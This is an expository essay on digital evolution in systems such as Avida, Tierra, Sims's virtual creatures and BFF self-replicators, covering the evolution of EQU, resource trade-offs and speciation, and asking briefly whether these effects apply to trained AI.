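# How simple selection produces complex adaptation in artificial life, and whether the results apply to trained AI

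## Digital organisms and how they evolve

Artificial life researchers study living processes by building them, mostly in software. Much of the work uses digital organisms, which are programs or simulated agents that copy themselves with errors and compete for limited resources. An experimenter writes one simple organism, fills a small simulated world with copies of it and lets the world run for thousands of generations. In the simplest worlds, an organism's success depends only on leaving descendants. In others, the experimenter also rewards certain tasks but doesn't specify how an organism must perform them.

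Four effects in these populations have drawn attention. One ancestor can give rise to several distinct lineages that coexist (speciation). Organisms can come to live off different resources, or off one another (niche formation). Lineages lose abilities that no longer help them reproduce (trait loss). A gain in one ability often comes with damage to another, which looks like a trade-off between goals and sometimes is one. Biologists know all four from nature, but the digital cases are interesting because the experimenter seems to have specified so little. Today's AI systems also come from a process with a simple measure of success. That process, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce a measured error. Despite this similarity, it is much less clear whether trained networks show the same four effects, because a network in ordinary training leaves no offspring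 and has no population to compete with.

### What evolution needs

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differences in fitness. Something must make copies of itself. The copies must sometimes differ in ways they pass on to their own copies, and some variants must leave more descendants than others because of those differences. None of these conditions requires DNA or cells, so a computer program can meet them.

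Most self-copying programs fail to meet the second condition. The computer viruses of the 1980s spread from machine to machine, but they did not evolve. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) traces the first attempt to fix this to Steen Rasmussen, who added mutation to Core War, a game in which programs fight over a computer's resources. He saw some evolution, but mutation produced so many unstable programs that he could not run proper experiments. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program. A year after Rasmussen's attempt, the ecologist Thomas Ray addressed this problem with Tierra, a simulated computer whose instruction set he had designed to tolerate mutation. In 1993 Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built Avida on the same idea, and it has become the most widely used system of this kind.

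### One life in Avida

An Avida organism's genome, the sequence passed from parent to offspring, is a loop of simple computer instructions drawn from a set of 26. Each organism also has its own virtual processor, a simulated chip with a little working memory, which carries out the instructions one after another. Some instructions move numbers around, some make the processor jump to another part of the loop, and some copy other instructions.

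In the 2003 experiments by Lenski and colleagues, every run began by filling a grid with room for 3,600 organisms with identical copies of a hand-written ancestor that could reproduce but do nothing else. Its genome was 50 instructions long. Fifteen instructions handled self-copying, and the other 35 were repeats of a single do-nothing instruction, which later mutations could overwrite.

To reproduce, an organism copies its genome into fresh memory one instruction at a time and then divides. The copying makes errors by design. Each copied instruction had a 0.0025 chance of changing into a different one, and each new genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. A 50-instruction genome therefore had 0.225 expected mutations per birth, and roughly one newborn in five differed from its parent. Most mutations in Avida are harmful or have no effect, but a small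 fraction are beneficial.

Avida then places the newborn at random in one of the eight cells around the parent or in the parent's own cell, and any organism already there dies. Because the grid is full, every birth replaces an existing organism. This creates competition, because an organism that copies itself slowly is more likely to be overwritten before it finishes.

Copying takes processor time, which Avida allocates in units, each enough to execute one instruction. The ancestor used 189 units to make one offspring. A lineage can outcompete others by evolving to copy itself using fewer units, or by obtaining more processor time, which requires it to compute something.

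### Nine logic functions

Avida supplies organisms with random 32-bit numbers, which are strings of 32 ones and zeros. An organism can read numbers in, manipulate them and output a result. Avida then checks whether the output is the correct result of applying one of a list of logic functions to the inputs. All 32 bits have to be right, so a random string would match any given function about once in four billion tries. A correct output permanently speeds up the organism's processor, which lets it copy itself faster. An organism can get this speedup only once per function in its lifetime.

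The usual list has nine logic functions, and *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) gives its common name, the "logic-9" environment. Only NAND exists as a ready-made instruction, and an organism must still combine it with input and output instructions to be rewarded. Organisms have to build the other eight functions by chaining NANDs together. For instance, applying NAND to a number and itself gives NOT, and applying NAND to two numbers and then NOT to the result gives AND. Lenski and colleagues set the rewards by difficulty, doubling them for each additional NAND that a function requires.

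| Function | An output bit is 1 when | Fewest NANDs | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input bit is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | at least one input bit is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR-NOT | the first is 1 or the second is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND-NOT | the first is 1 and the second is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the two differ | 4 | 16 |
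| EQU ("equals") | the two match | 5 | 32 |

The experimenters chose these multipliers, which compound into huge incentives. An organism that performs NOT and AND runs 2 × 4 = 8 times as fast as an otherwise identical one that performs neither. One that performs all nine runs 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as fast as one that performs none.

Fitness is the expected rate at which an organism leaves descendants in a given environment and population. In this version of Avida one can write it down:

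$$\text{fitness} = \frac{L \times M}{C}$$

Here *L* is the length of the genome, *M* is the product of all the multipliers the organism has earned (Avida's term is "merit"), and *C* is the number of instructions it executes to produce one offspring. The ancestor scores 50 × 1 / 189, or about 0.26. Reducing *C* from 189 to 150 would raise that by about a quarter, while evolving NOT without increasing *C* would double it. *L* is in the numerator because Avida gives longer genomes more processor time, which offsets the extra work of copying them. Without that allowance, shorter genomes would nearly always have an advantage.

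In Avida, organisms that copy themselves quickly fill more cells than slower ones. The formula is the researchers' description of how fast an organism should copy. It resembles a score to maximise, but Avida isn't quite an ordinary optimisation program, because nothing in the system ranks the organisms and picks parents.

### Phenotype, selection, drift and niche

An organism's phenotype is what it does, as distinct from the genome that produces that behavior. Avida researchers usually mean the set of logic functions the organism performs. There are nine functions, and an organism either performs each one or doesn't, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible phenotypes. Many different genomes share one phenotype. One genome can also have several phenotypes, because the numbers an organism receives can affect which computations succeed. Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna (2023), in *Ontology for the Avida digital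 evolution platform*, describe a genome in their database that has the same phenotype under most of the first eight sets of random inputs, but has a different one under the second set and performs no functions under the eighth.

A population's make-up changes through selection, which follows from differences in fitness, and through drift, which follows from chance. In Avida, a newborn overwrites a randomly chosen neighbour, so a type that is no better or worse than its rivals will still vary in number, and may disappear or take over. Drift matters more in smaller populations. Both processes shape successful lineages. Lenski and colleagues followed one line of descent from the ancestor to the first organism that could perform EQU. Of its 111 genetic changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. They suggest that most of the harmful changes were slight and may have hitchhiked,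 spreading because a helpful mutation soon arose in the same genome. We therefore can't assume that every feature of an evolved organism is there because it helped.

A niche is a set of resources and conditions that supports one way of living. The basic Avida world has only one niche. The reward for EQU doesn't shrink as more organisms collect it, so the type with the highest fitness can spread across the grid. Copying, heritable variation and differences in reproduction are enough for evolution, as *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* (2021) points out, but they don't guarantee a stable community of different organisms. Such a community is possible only if the world offers more than one survival strategy and groups with different strategies can coexist.

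### Tierra, and agents with neural networks

Tierra doesn't reward programs for performing particular functions. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) treated processor time as the counterpart of energy and computer memory as the counterpart of space, and let programs compete only for these. The ancestral program was 80 instructions long, written in a language of 32 instructions, and lived in a shared block of memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions. According to Ray (1995), 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions did nothing when executed but served as markers. To jump elsewhere, a Tierran program gives a short pattern instead of a numerical address, and the system looks for the nearest complementary pattern. Ray based this on how protein molecules find each other by shape, and it helps programs keep working after mutations move their parts.

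A program in Tierra can write only in its own patch of the soup, but it can read and execute its neighbours' code, which later allowed parasites to evolve. Avida prevents this by default by giving each organism private memory. The two systems also handle death differently. In Messenger, a University of Delaware periodical, Ray described Tierra's "reaper", which kills the oldest creatures or those that have made the most errors, and its "slicer", which divides processor time evenly. Because creatures got equal time and could earn no bonus, selection favoured rapid copying, and genomes shrank.

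Ray deliberately left out any task. He argued that organisms cannot invent unforeseen ways of succeeding if the simulator picks the winners by criteria written in advance. Tierra is the cleaner test of what survival alone can produce, but it is still partly designed, since someone had to decide that error-prone programs should die sooner.

Other worlds use simulated animals instead of bare programs. In Polyworld, each agent has a small neural network, a web of simple connected units that turns what the agent sees into actions such as moving, eating, attacking and signalling a wish to mate. The network's connections also change with use during the agent's life, so both learning and evolution shape behaviour. Geb's agents do not learn during their lives. They choose among five actions (mate, fight, turn left, turn right, go forward), and their networks grow from an inherited genome, so any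 skill must have evolved. These worlds resemble modern AI more closely than Avida does because a neural network controls behaviour, but they are also much harder to analyse. Geb's agents, for example, often spin in circles while trying to mate and fight, and working out their ecology means analysing all of that movement.

### Why researchers use them

Speed is the obvious reason to study evolution in digital organisms. Bacteria take most of a year to go through 2,000 generations, while most digital systems take less than an hour. Richard Lenski, who works with Avida and also runs a long-term experiment on bacteria, told O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, that precision mattered more to him than speed.

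A single run of the EQU experiments would have revealed very little, so the team ran evolution 50 times under each of two sets of rewards, changing only the seed of the random number generator between runs in a set. When simpler functions were rewarded as well as EQU, the population evolved EQU in 23 runs. When only EQU was rewarded, it never evolved, although those populations tried more genotypes on average (about 21 million against 12 million). The populations needed rewards for simpler functions before they could evolve EQU.

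Lenski and colleagues also had a record of every ancestor. In the run they studied most closely, the mutation immediately before EQU appeared destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever carried that genotype. Fossils would probably leave it unclear whether the lineage had needed this mutation or merely survived it, but here the team could reverse the mutation in the first organism that performed EQU. When they did, the organism could no longer perform EQU. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation immediately before it was harmful, and in three of those five EQU depended on that mutation. The team also disabled the instructions in the first EQU genome one at a time and found that 35 of the 60 were necessary for the function.

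The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala was not persuaded. "Computers can give you only what you put in," he told O'Neill. He was partly right. The experimenters chose the functions and the reward for each, and the run of 50 failures shows how much the rewards mattered. But they did not write the evolved programs. Their own shortest program for EQU took 19 instructions, while most of the evolved versions needed more, up to 43, and the lineages took between 51 and 721 genetic changes to reach them. The meaning of an Avida result therefore depends a good deal on what that particular world rewarded.

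## What a minimal objective is and how it creates several demands

The goal of an evolving system can be simple in three senses. It may be a single number, such as swimming speed. It may name no particular trait or behaviour, so that success means only something like surviving and reproducing. Or the system may compute no score at all, so that the outcome depends on which programs persist and multiply. These senses are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes evolved behaviour look more surprising than it should, because readers mistake a score that specifies what the experimenter wants for one that doesn't.

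A minimal objective is a measure of success that specifies no trait or behaviour. The system may or may not compute it as a score. An explicit fitness function is a score, written by the experimenter, that determines which individuals reproduce. Under implicit selection there is no such score, and some types become common because they survive and reproduce more than others in the simulated world. Avida can have a fitness formula and still use implicit selection, because the formula only describes what happens.

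### From a score for swimming to no score

Karl Sims's virtual creatures, from 1994, are a clear example of selection by an explicit fitness function. Each creature is a jointed body made of blocks, moved by a small network of simulated neurons, and both the body and the network evolve. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* reports that Sims selected for swimming, walking, jumping, following, and competing for control of a green cube. A typical population had 300 creatures. The program put each one into a simulated physical world for a few seconds, gave it a fitness score, and kept the best fifth. It then filled the empty places with offspring it made from the survivors, so the creatures did not copy themselves.

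Sims scored swimming with a single number, but that number reflected several requirements. He measured speed, then adjusted the measure so that creatures would not score well by swimming in circles, and gave extra weight to the end of the test so that one good push at the start would not be enough. On land he had to let each creature collapse before the test began, because otherwise a tall one could score well by falling over. Each adjustment specified a little more of what he meant by swimming or walking. He still left the method open, and the creatures evolved paddles, flippers, wagging tails and long bodies that moved like water snakes. Some evolved methods he hadn't wanted, and his page includes outtakes of creatures that "cheated" in unexpected ways.

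In Avida, selection is implicit but the objective isn't minimal, because the experimenter explicitly lists nine logic functions to reward.

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, removed the rewards and kept only death. Their organisms were small neural networks that lived in a row of cells. At every time step, each organism had some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell, so organisms that lived longer tended to leave more copies. In the simplest world, an organism had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and it died when the pole tipped too far. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 time steps on average. Some time after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants filled the row.

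Schmidgall and Hays describe this as intelligent behaviour without any reward or objective. I think that is only half right, because the organisms are given no score but the rule for dying does much of what a score would do. In their version of the video game Pong, an organism died when its opponent scored a point and gained nothing by winning. The population evolved to keep the paddle in one spot, to which the opponent, following a fixed program, always returned the ball. In a boxing game they tried two rules. When falling behind on points was fatal, the organisms evolved to stay slightly ahead and run down the clock. When taking a single punch was fatal, they evolved to stand in a corner and jab constantly, which kept the opponent from ever throwing one.

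Tierra comes closer to a minimal objective, since its programs compete only for processor time and memory. Nobody rewarded the programs for efficiency, but Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that they could evolve to make their copying algorithm 5.75 times as efficient in a few hours. Some evolved a technique that human programmers also use, called unrolling the loop, in which a program copies several instructions on each pass through its copying loop and so spends less time on the steps that control the loop.

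But in Tierra, the number of instructions a program may execute each turn is proportional to its length raised to a power that the experimenter chooses. Ray explains that with a power of one, selection is neutral about size. Above one, long programs get more time per instruction than short ones, and below one they get less. An experimenter can therefore switch Tierra from favouring small programs to favouring large ones by changing this exponent, without including size in any goal.

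### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that can already copy itself. The experiments in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) start without one. The main experiment began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their language, BFF, is a variant of a deliberately tiny programming language, and only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These instructions move two pointers along the string, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and loop.

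In each round the system picks pairs of programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the combined 128 bytes as one program, and cuts the result in half again. Because the instructions act on the same string that contains them, a running program can rewrite itself and its partner. The system never adds or removes programs, but if one happens to copy itself over its partner, two copies go back into the soup instead of one. This is enough for selection, because each copy may do the same in later rounds.

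Self-copying programs took over the soup in about 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. The team argued that they arose mainly from programs modifying themselves and one another, rather than from lucky starting strings or random mutation. In a set of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds, takeovers occurred in only 3, so the starting strings could rarely have contained a successful replicator. Takeovers still occurred in about half of the runs without mutation.

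This evidence was limited because the team could detect replicators only after they had spread, by measuring how repetitive the soup had become. In *BFF*, a follow-up from the same group at Google, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested for replicators directly by running a program repeatedly against random noise and checking whether its copies still worked. With this test, they counted how many programs they had to examine before finding the first replicator.

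| How the programs were produced | Programs examined before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Running the BFF soup | 5 million |
| Fresh random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Fresh random strings, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful number added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction between programs works better than blind guessing for finding replicators, but guessing with a better mix of bytes works far better still. Fresh strings bring in far more randomness than the soup does, but the mix of bytes still mattered when Knierim and colleagues instead changed only one byte in a hundred at each step. The best mix needed about 1 million programs, while equally likely bytes needed 440 million. A replicator does need interaction to spread, because in a population of isolated programs it has nothing to copy itself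 onto. When the team stopped the soup from building up strings out of earlier copied pieces, replicators still appeared but could not take over.

That correction leaves intact the more important result that selection can begin in a system with no score and no ancestor. But it does mean looking for the designer's contribution in the choice of language, which strongly affects how common replicators are among the strings the system tries, and therefore how soon one appears. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report a failure that shows this. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes. They designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough. When they planted a replicator in either soup, its copies often took over, but none arose from random code, even after billions of executions.

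Another experiment in the same work shows competing pressures without a stated goal. It used a language called Forth and one continuous tape of 65,536 bytes. Each run started at a random place on the tape and stopped at an error or after 1,000 instructions. The replicators that emerged usually had a long stretch of useless code followed by a short working part, which in one example was seven instructions long. The team says this is probably because a run that begins in the middle of the working part tends to crash, and padding in front makes a clean start more likely. But padding also takes time to copy, so a heavily padded program makes fewer copies. Robustness and speed therefore compete, even though neither was specified as a goal, because both affect how many copies a program leaves.

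### One objective under a budget

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose an organism has 10 units of energy to divide between foraging, *f*, and defence, *d*. Foraging determines how many offspring it can produce, and defence determines what fraction of them survive. The number of surviving offspring is

$$W = f \times \frac{d}{d+k}, \qquad f + d = 10$$

where *k* measures how dangerous the world is. It is the amount of defence at which exactly half of the offspring survive. *W* is the only measure of success, and it mentions neither caution nor appetite.

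The best split depends on what a little extra energy would add to *W* in each use. Calculus gives these marginal values:

$$\text{foraging: } \frac{d}{d+k} \qquad\qquad \text{defence: } \frac{f\,k}{(d+k)^2}$$

If the two differ, the organism could leave more offspring by moving some energy to the more valuable use, so they must be equal at the best split. Solving for that point gives $d = \sqrt{k^2 + 10k} - k$.

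| Danger *k* | Foraging *f* | Defence *d* | Offspring *W* | Value of extra foraging | Value of extra defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| **8** | **6** | **4** | **2.00** | **0.33** | **0.33** |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 1.71 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 2.25 | 6 | 4 | 3.84 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| **2.25** | **7** | **3** | **4.00** | **0.57** | **0.57** |

When danger *k* is 8, the best split is 6 units of energy for foraging and 4 for defence. A third of the offspring survive, which leaves 2, and extra energy adds 1/3 of a surviving offspring per unit, whether it goes to foraging or defence. If *k* falls to 2.25, a unit of defence at that split adds only about half as much as a unit of foraging, so the best split becomes 7 and 3.

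The marginal values give the rate at which a unit of defence exchanges for a unit of foraging, measured in offspring, and the environment sets that rate through *k*. The objective is the same in both worlds, and only the exchange rate differs. Someone who watched both populations without knowing about *k* might still conclude that the organisms in the dangerous world cared more about safety, which would be a fair description of their behaviour. Each way of dividing the full 10 units between foraging and defence is a possible compromise, and together these compromises form what engineers call a Pareto front. The danger level determines which one leaves the most offspring.

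Organisms don't need to know the trade-offs, either. In the safer world, a lineage that inherits the old split leaves 3.84 offspring for every 4 that its rival leaves. This 4% disadvantage compounds each generation. If the two lineages start equally common, after 100 generations the old type has fewer than 2 members for every 100 of the new one, ignoring genetic drift.

One objective looks like two here because the budget is limited and the value of each use depends on how much the organism spends on the other. If the number of offspring were *W* = 2*f* + *d*, with the same budget, a unit of foraging would always be worth twice as much as a unit of defence, and the best organism would put all 10 units into foraging. In the original formula, each use becomes less valuable relative to the other as the organism spends more on it, and an organism with no defence leaves no surviving offspring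 however well it forages.

Schmidgall and Hays simulated a two-jointed arm that gained energy by touching a target, which then moved elsewhere. The arm died if its energy ran out. The arms evolved to spin rapidly while folding and unfolding, which swept the tip across every place the target could be, although the researchers had expected careful reaching. When the researchers made movement use energy, the arms evolved slow, precise reaching. Survival was the only criterion in both cases. The pair present the first solution they obtained in each world, so the example shows that making movement use energy can change which behaviour evolves, but not how reliably it does.

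### The evolution of EQU as a matter of prices

In Avida, the experimenters set many of the trade-offs themselves through the rewards they choose. For a genome of fixed length, a function that multiplies merit (the product of an organism's rewards) by 4 is beneficial as long as it increases the work of reproduction by less than a factor of 4. The rewards also determine trade-offs between functions. EQU multiplies merit by 32 and AND by 4, so an organism that gains EQU and loses AND ends up with 8 times its previous merit.

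Such exchanges were common in the experiments of Lenski and colleagues. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that first produced it also destroyed at least one function the parent had performed. In 13, it made copying less efficient. If EQU had not been rewarded, 20 of the 23 mutations would have been harmful on balance.

The same arithmetic explains the strangest step in the lineage that the team studied most closely, the loss of NAND just before EQU appeared. Losing NAND halves merit, and the mutation that then produced EQU also destroyed AND. Ignoring any effect on copying, the two steps together multiplied merit by 32 / (2 × 4) = 4. But selection acts on each organism as it is, so the first step was a disadvantage until the second occurred. The lineage survived because the second mutation followed at once. Earlier, another mutation had damaged copying and cut fitness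 by more than half, and the next mutation, in a distant part of the genome, repaired the harm. A rule that removed every organism less fit than its parent would have ended this lineage at the first of the 18 harmful changes on its way to EQU.

Changing which functions earned rewards changed what evolved. The 50 populations rewarded only for EQU never produced it, but they kept evolving. They tended towards smaller genomes and faster generations, much as Tierra's programs did, because faster copying was the only change within reach that gave any advantage. Fifty failures don't prove that EQU was impossible under these conditions (a true success rate of up to about 6% could produce them), but the difference from the 23 successes in 50 with the full set of rewards is far too large to be due to chance.

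The team also tested whether EQU could evolve without rewards for some of the eight simpler functions. They ran ten populations under each of 36 schemes, 8 that stopped rewarding one simpler function and 28 that stopped rewarding two. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when every function was rewarded. If the missing rewards made no difference, a gap of this size would still arise by chance about 8 times in 100. The parents of the first EQU organisms performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, but no single function was present in every parent.

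The simpler functions seem to have helped by keeping useful parts in the genome. Of the 35 instructions that EQU needed when it first appeared in the closely studied lineage, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. Evolution had added 27 of the 35 to what the ancestor provided, and all but one of those appeared in the lineage before EQU did. Without the smaller rewards, selection would not have favored such parts while the rest were missing. Finding them all at once was very unlikely, because even at the ancestor's length of 50 instructions, about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ genomes are possible, and the average population in the EQU-only group tried about 2 × 10⁷. One very large reward was not enough to produce EQU, which is a reason for caution about claims that a single reward is enough to produce general abilities in AI.

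### Taylor's objection

If the smaller rewards made EQU possible, then perhaps the experimenters, rather than evolution, supplied the complexity. Tim Taylor, an artificial life researcher then at the University of Edinburgh, made this criticism soon after the EQU results appeared. In *Niche Construction and the Evolution of Complexity*, he argued that Avida's organisms became more complex only because someone had put nine progressively harder functions into their world and rewarded each one. Once the organisms had solved these, evolution stabilized. He repeated the criticism a decade later in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2014), arguing that the experimenters had engineered the drive towards complexity into the environment.

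Lenski and colleagues anticipated a similar objection, writing that some readers might accuse them of having "stacked the deck". They answered that Darwin's theory says complex features develop from simpler ones that were useful in their own right, so a fair test has to include useful simpler features. The EQU-only populations serve as the control, and they behaved as the theory predicts.

This is a good answer to the team's question of whether random mutation and selection can build a feature that needs dozens of parts working together. The 36 reduced schemes strengthen it. If EQU had depended on a fixed series of rewarded steps laid out by the experimenters, removing a step would probably have caused trouble, but EQU evolved under every scheme. The rewards also didn't contain the solutions, since Avida checked only the output.

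The reward list is a weaker answer to Taylor's question of where a lasting drive towards complexity comes from. The experimenters built that drive in by giving larger multipliers for more difficult functions, which makes the list itself a scale of complexity. The drive is also limited, because an organism that performs all nine functions can gain nothing further except by copying itself more efficiently. Researchers disagree more broadly about whether any artificial system escapes such limits on growth in complexity.

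Taylor does not think removing the rewards would solve the problem. Tierra has no list of functions to reward, yet Taylor notes that each run eventually reached a point where only neutral changes appeared. He blames this partly on Tierra's language, which lets programs find, read and execute each other's code but offers them few other ways to interact. By contrast, some of the results that impressed him most came from Sims, who did use explicit fitness functions. When Sims had pairs of creatures fight over a cube, each creature's score depended on its opponent, so the standard rose as opponents improved. Taylor also gives much of the credit to the simulated physics, which allowed bodies to push, block and grab in ways nobody had listed in advance.

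Taylor's alternative model applies this idea. Organisms live on a grid in which 100 numbers describe the conditions at each location, such as temperature or the level of a nutrient. An organism's genes determine which conditions suit it, and the closer the match on the conditions it is sensitive to, the more likely it is to reproduce. Every organism also alters the conditions around it. Over 5,000 time steps the average number of genes rose from 1 to about 14 or 15, and Taylor concluded that the organisms' effects on their surroundings were driving the increase. The model scores how closely organisms match their conditions, so unlike Tierra it has an explicit fitness function. But Taylor did not build in a series of harder tasks. The demands on organisms change because each new kind of organism alters the conditions its neighbours face.

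## How one ancestor gives rise to several species

Biologists usually define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. This definition doesn't work for Avida's organisms, which reproduce without a partner. For asexual digital organisms like these, a species is a persistent cluster of closely related organisms that is distinct from other clusters.

The word "persistent" excludes the ordinary variety found in every Avida population, where mutation keeps adding new genomes but most of their lineages soon die out. Chow (2005), in *Speciation in Digital Organisms*, distinguished this variety from lasting splits by tracing the ancestry of the survivors. An update, Avida's unit of time, is long enough for the average organism to execute 30 instructions. In one run of 400,000 updates, everything alive at the end descended from a single organism that had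 lived about 50,000 updates earlier. In another, four lineages separated at around update 100,000 and all survived to the end. Both final populations contained many different genomes, but only the second contained several species.

Populations that never interact can also diverge. *Bifurcation into functional niches in adaptation* (White and Adami, 2004) studied 501 Avida populations that evolved in identical environments. Some evolved organisms that copied themselves quickly, while others evolved complex organisms that exploited more of the environment but lived longer and copied themselves more slowly. The two kinds of population diverged early and never converged. White and Adami explain this using the geneticist Sewall Wright's picture of a landscape with several peaks, where height represents fitness. Selection moves a population uphill, so an early accident can determine which peak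 it climbs. To reach another peak, the population would first have to pass through less fit genomes.

White and Adami call the two strategies niches, but the organisms using them evolved in separate runs, which is not enough evidence to call them two species. A fast copier in one run never competed with a complex organism in another, and in a shared world the fitter type might have taken over. The 501 runs show that one ancestor can lead to either outcome, but not that one population can sustain both. For two types to coexist, something has to hold back the fitter one as it spreads.

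### The advantage of being rare

One ancestor can give rise to several species through negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does better the rarer it is. Suppose a world holds 100 organisms and supplies 100 units of resource A and 100 units of resource B in each generation. Each organism uses only one of the resources and shares it equally with the others that use it.

| Users of A | Users of B | Units for each user of A | Units for each user of B |
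|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 70 | 30 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 70 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

When only 10 organisms use B, each gets nine times as much as a user of A, so users of B leave more offspring and become more common. As they do, their advantage shrinks, and it disappears when 50 use each. If the number using B rises to 70, users of A have the advantage and become more common until the two groups are equal again.

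The supplies don't have to be equal. With supplies $R_A$ and $R_B$ and numbers of users $n_A$ and $n_B$, the shares are equal when

$$\frac{R_A}{n_A} = \frac{R_B}{n_B}$$

If the world supplied 150 units of A and 50 of B, the population would settle at 75 users of A and 25 of B, and the smaller group would persist.

The two types cannot coexist indefinitely if rewards do not shrink with use. Suppose every user of A gets 2 units and every user of B gets 2.1, however many users there are. B's users then have a 5% advantage whether they are rare or common. If offspring are proportional to units, B's users grow from 10% of the population to about 94% in 100 generations, and they keep spreading. Even if the two rewards were exactly equal, random drift would eventually eliminate one type. The original EQU experiments had fixed rewards of this kind.

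The example also leaves out organisms that use both resources. In a population split 50 and 50, an organism that could use both without any drawback would collect about 4 units, and its descendants would replace both specialists. Coexistence between specialists therefore depends on trade-offs as well as on resources that run down.

### Nine resources that run down

According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, Avida researchers kept to worlds with one niche for seven years because they wanted to understand the simple case first. In 2002, Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria published experiments in which the reward for each function came from a supply that organisms could deplete. *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources* (Walker, 2012) reports that stable communities of several coexisting types could evolve from competition for these supplies.

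In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues used the same arrangement to study why habitats with intermediate productivity often have the most species. Productivity is the rate at which energy flows through a habitat. Several explanations relied on differences between places or on predators, so the team built a world with neither.

Each population had 3,000 organisms, all descended from an ancestor that could copy itself but performed no logic functions. Each of the nine usual functions had its own resource, and all the resources were worth the same per unit. A newborn replaced an organism chosen at random from the whole population, so no part of the world differed from any other. There were no parasites, and organisms produced no waste that others could live on. Every organism also received enough energy to reproduce without performing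 any function.

The team varied only the inflow of the nine resources, from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update, and ran 25 populations at each of seven rates. One percent of each resource flowed out every update, so an unused resource built up to 100 times its inflow. The stock of each resource available to the 3,000 organisms could therefore reach 10 units at the lowest inflow, 1,000 at an inflow of 10, and 10 million at the highest.

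After 400,000 updates, the populations with an inflow of 10 had about 3.5 species on average, and those with inflows of 100 and 1,000 had about three. At the lowest and highest inflows, a single species usually dominated. At the lowest, the reward for a new function was too small to make up for the time spent performing it, so organisms lived on the basic allowance. At the highest, organisms could not use up the resources, so rare types lost their advantage. The type that copied itself fastest took over, and it performed only the simpler functions.

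When Chow let the populations with an inflow of 10 run for twice as long, the average number of species stayed at about 3.5. The team saw at most six species in any run, although competition would have been lowest among nine specialists, each using its own resource. In the six-species community they describe, one species lived on a single resource while another used five. Chow suggests that a simple function such as NAND may be so easy to add that it benefits an organism even when many others already perform it. This overlap leaves fewer unused resources for a new species.

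Starting from a simple ancestor might have made splitting easier, because its descendants had nine functions to gain. Chow repeated the experiment with five evolved generalists that could each perform all nine. The number of species still peaked at intermediate resource inflow, although the peak was slightly lower. Descendants of the generalists became specialists partly by losing functions. One ancestor can therefore split into several species whether it starts with none of the rewarded functions or all of them.

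These counts don't prove that the species could coexist indefinitely, since one might have been slowly replacing the others when the run ended. The team tested this with the six-species community. They switched mutation off, represented each species by its most common genotype, and put a few members of each species in turn among large numbers of the other five. All six species increased when rare, and all six tests ended with the same proportions, as negative frequency-dependent selection predicts. If one species had been replacing the others, the others would not have increased when rare.

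Chow also introduced species from one community into another, in 350 tests. No test ended with more than one extinction. When a resident species died out, it tended to be the one whose use of resources most resembled the invader's, as expected if the two were competing for a niche.

### How to count species without sex

The figure of 3.5 species depends on the procedure for dividing organisms into species. Chow and colleagues measured the distance between two organisms by counting the mutant ancestors on the path from one back to their latest common ancestor and forward to the other. Their program first treats the whole population as one cluster, finds the most central genotype and adds up every organism's distance from it. If the total exceeds a cutoff, the program adds a second centre, assigns each organism to the nearer one and adds up the distances again. It keeps adding centres until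 the total falls below the cutoff.

Chow chose the cutoff by running 50 populations in a world where resources never ran down, so each population should contain one species. The chosen cutoff classifies about 75% of such populations as a single species and splits the rest into two or more. An average slightly above one is therefore little evidence of more than one species, but an average of 3.5 is well above this background. Chow also tried cutoffs that classified between 50% and 97.5% of the populations as a single species, and the peak at intermediate inflow appeared with all of them.

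Resource use provides a separate check, because the program looks only at descent. Chow listed how many times an organism performed each of the nine functions in its life, and treated the list as an arrow in nine dimensions. For two such lists **a** and **b**, the angle θ between the arrows is given by

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The angle between two organisms is 0° if they use the same resources in the same proportions and 90° if they have no resource in common. An organism that performs only NOT is at 45° to one that performs NOT and OR equally often.

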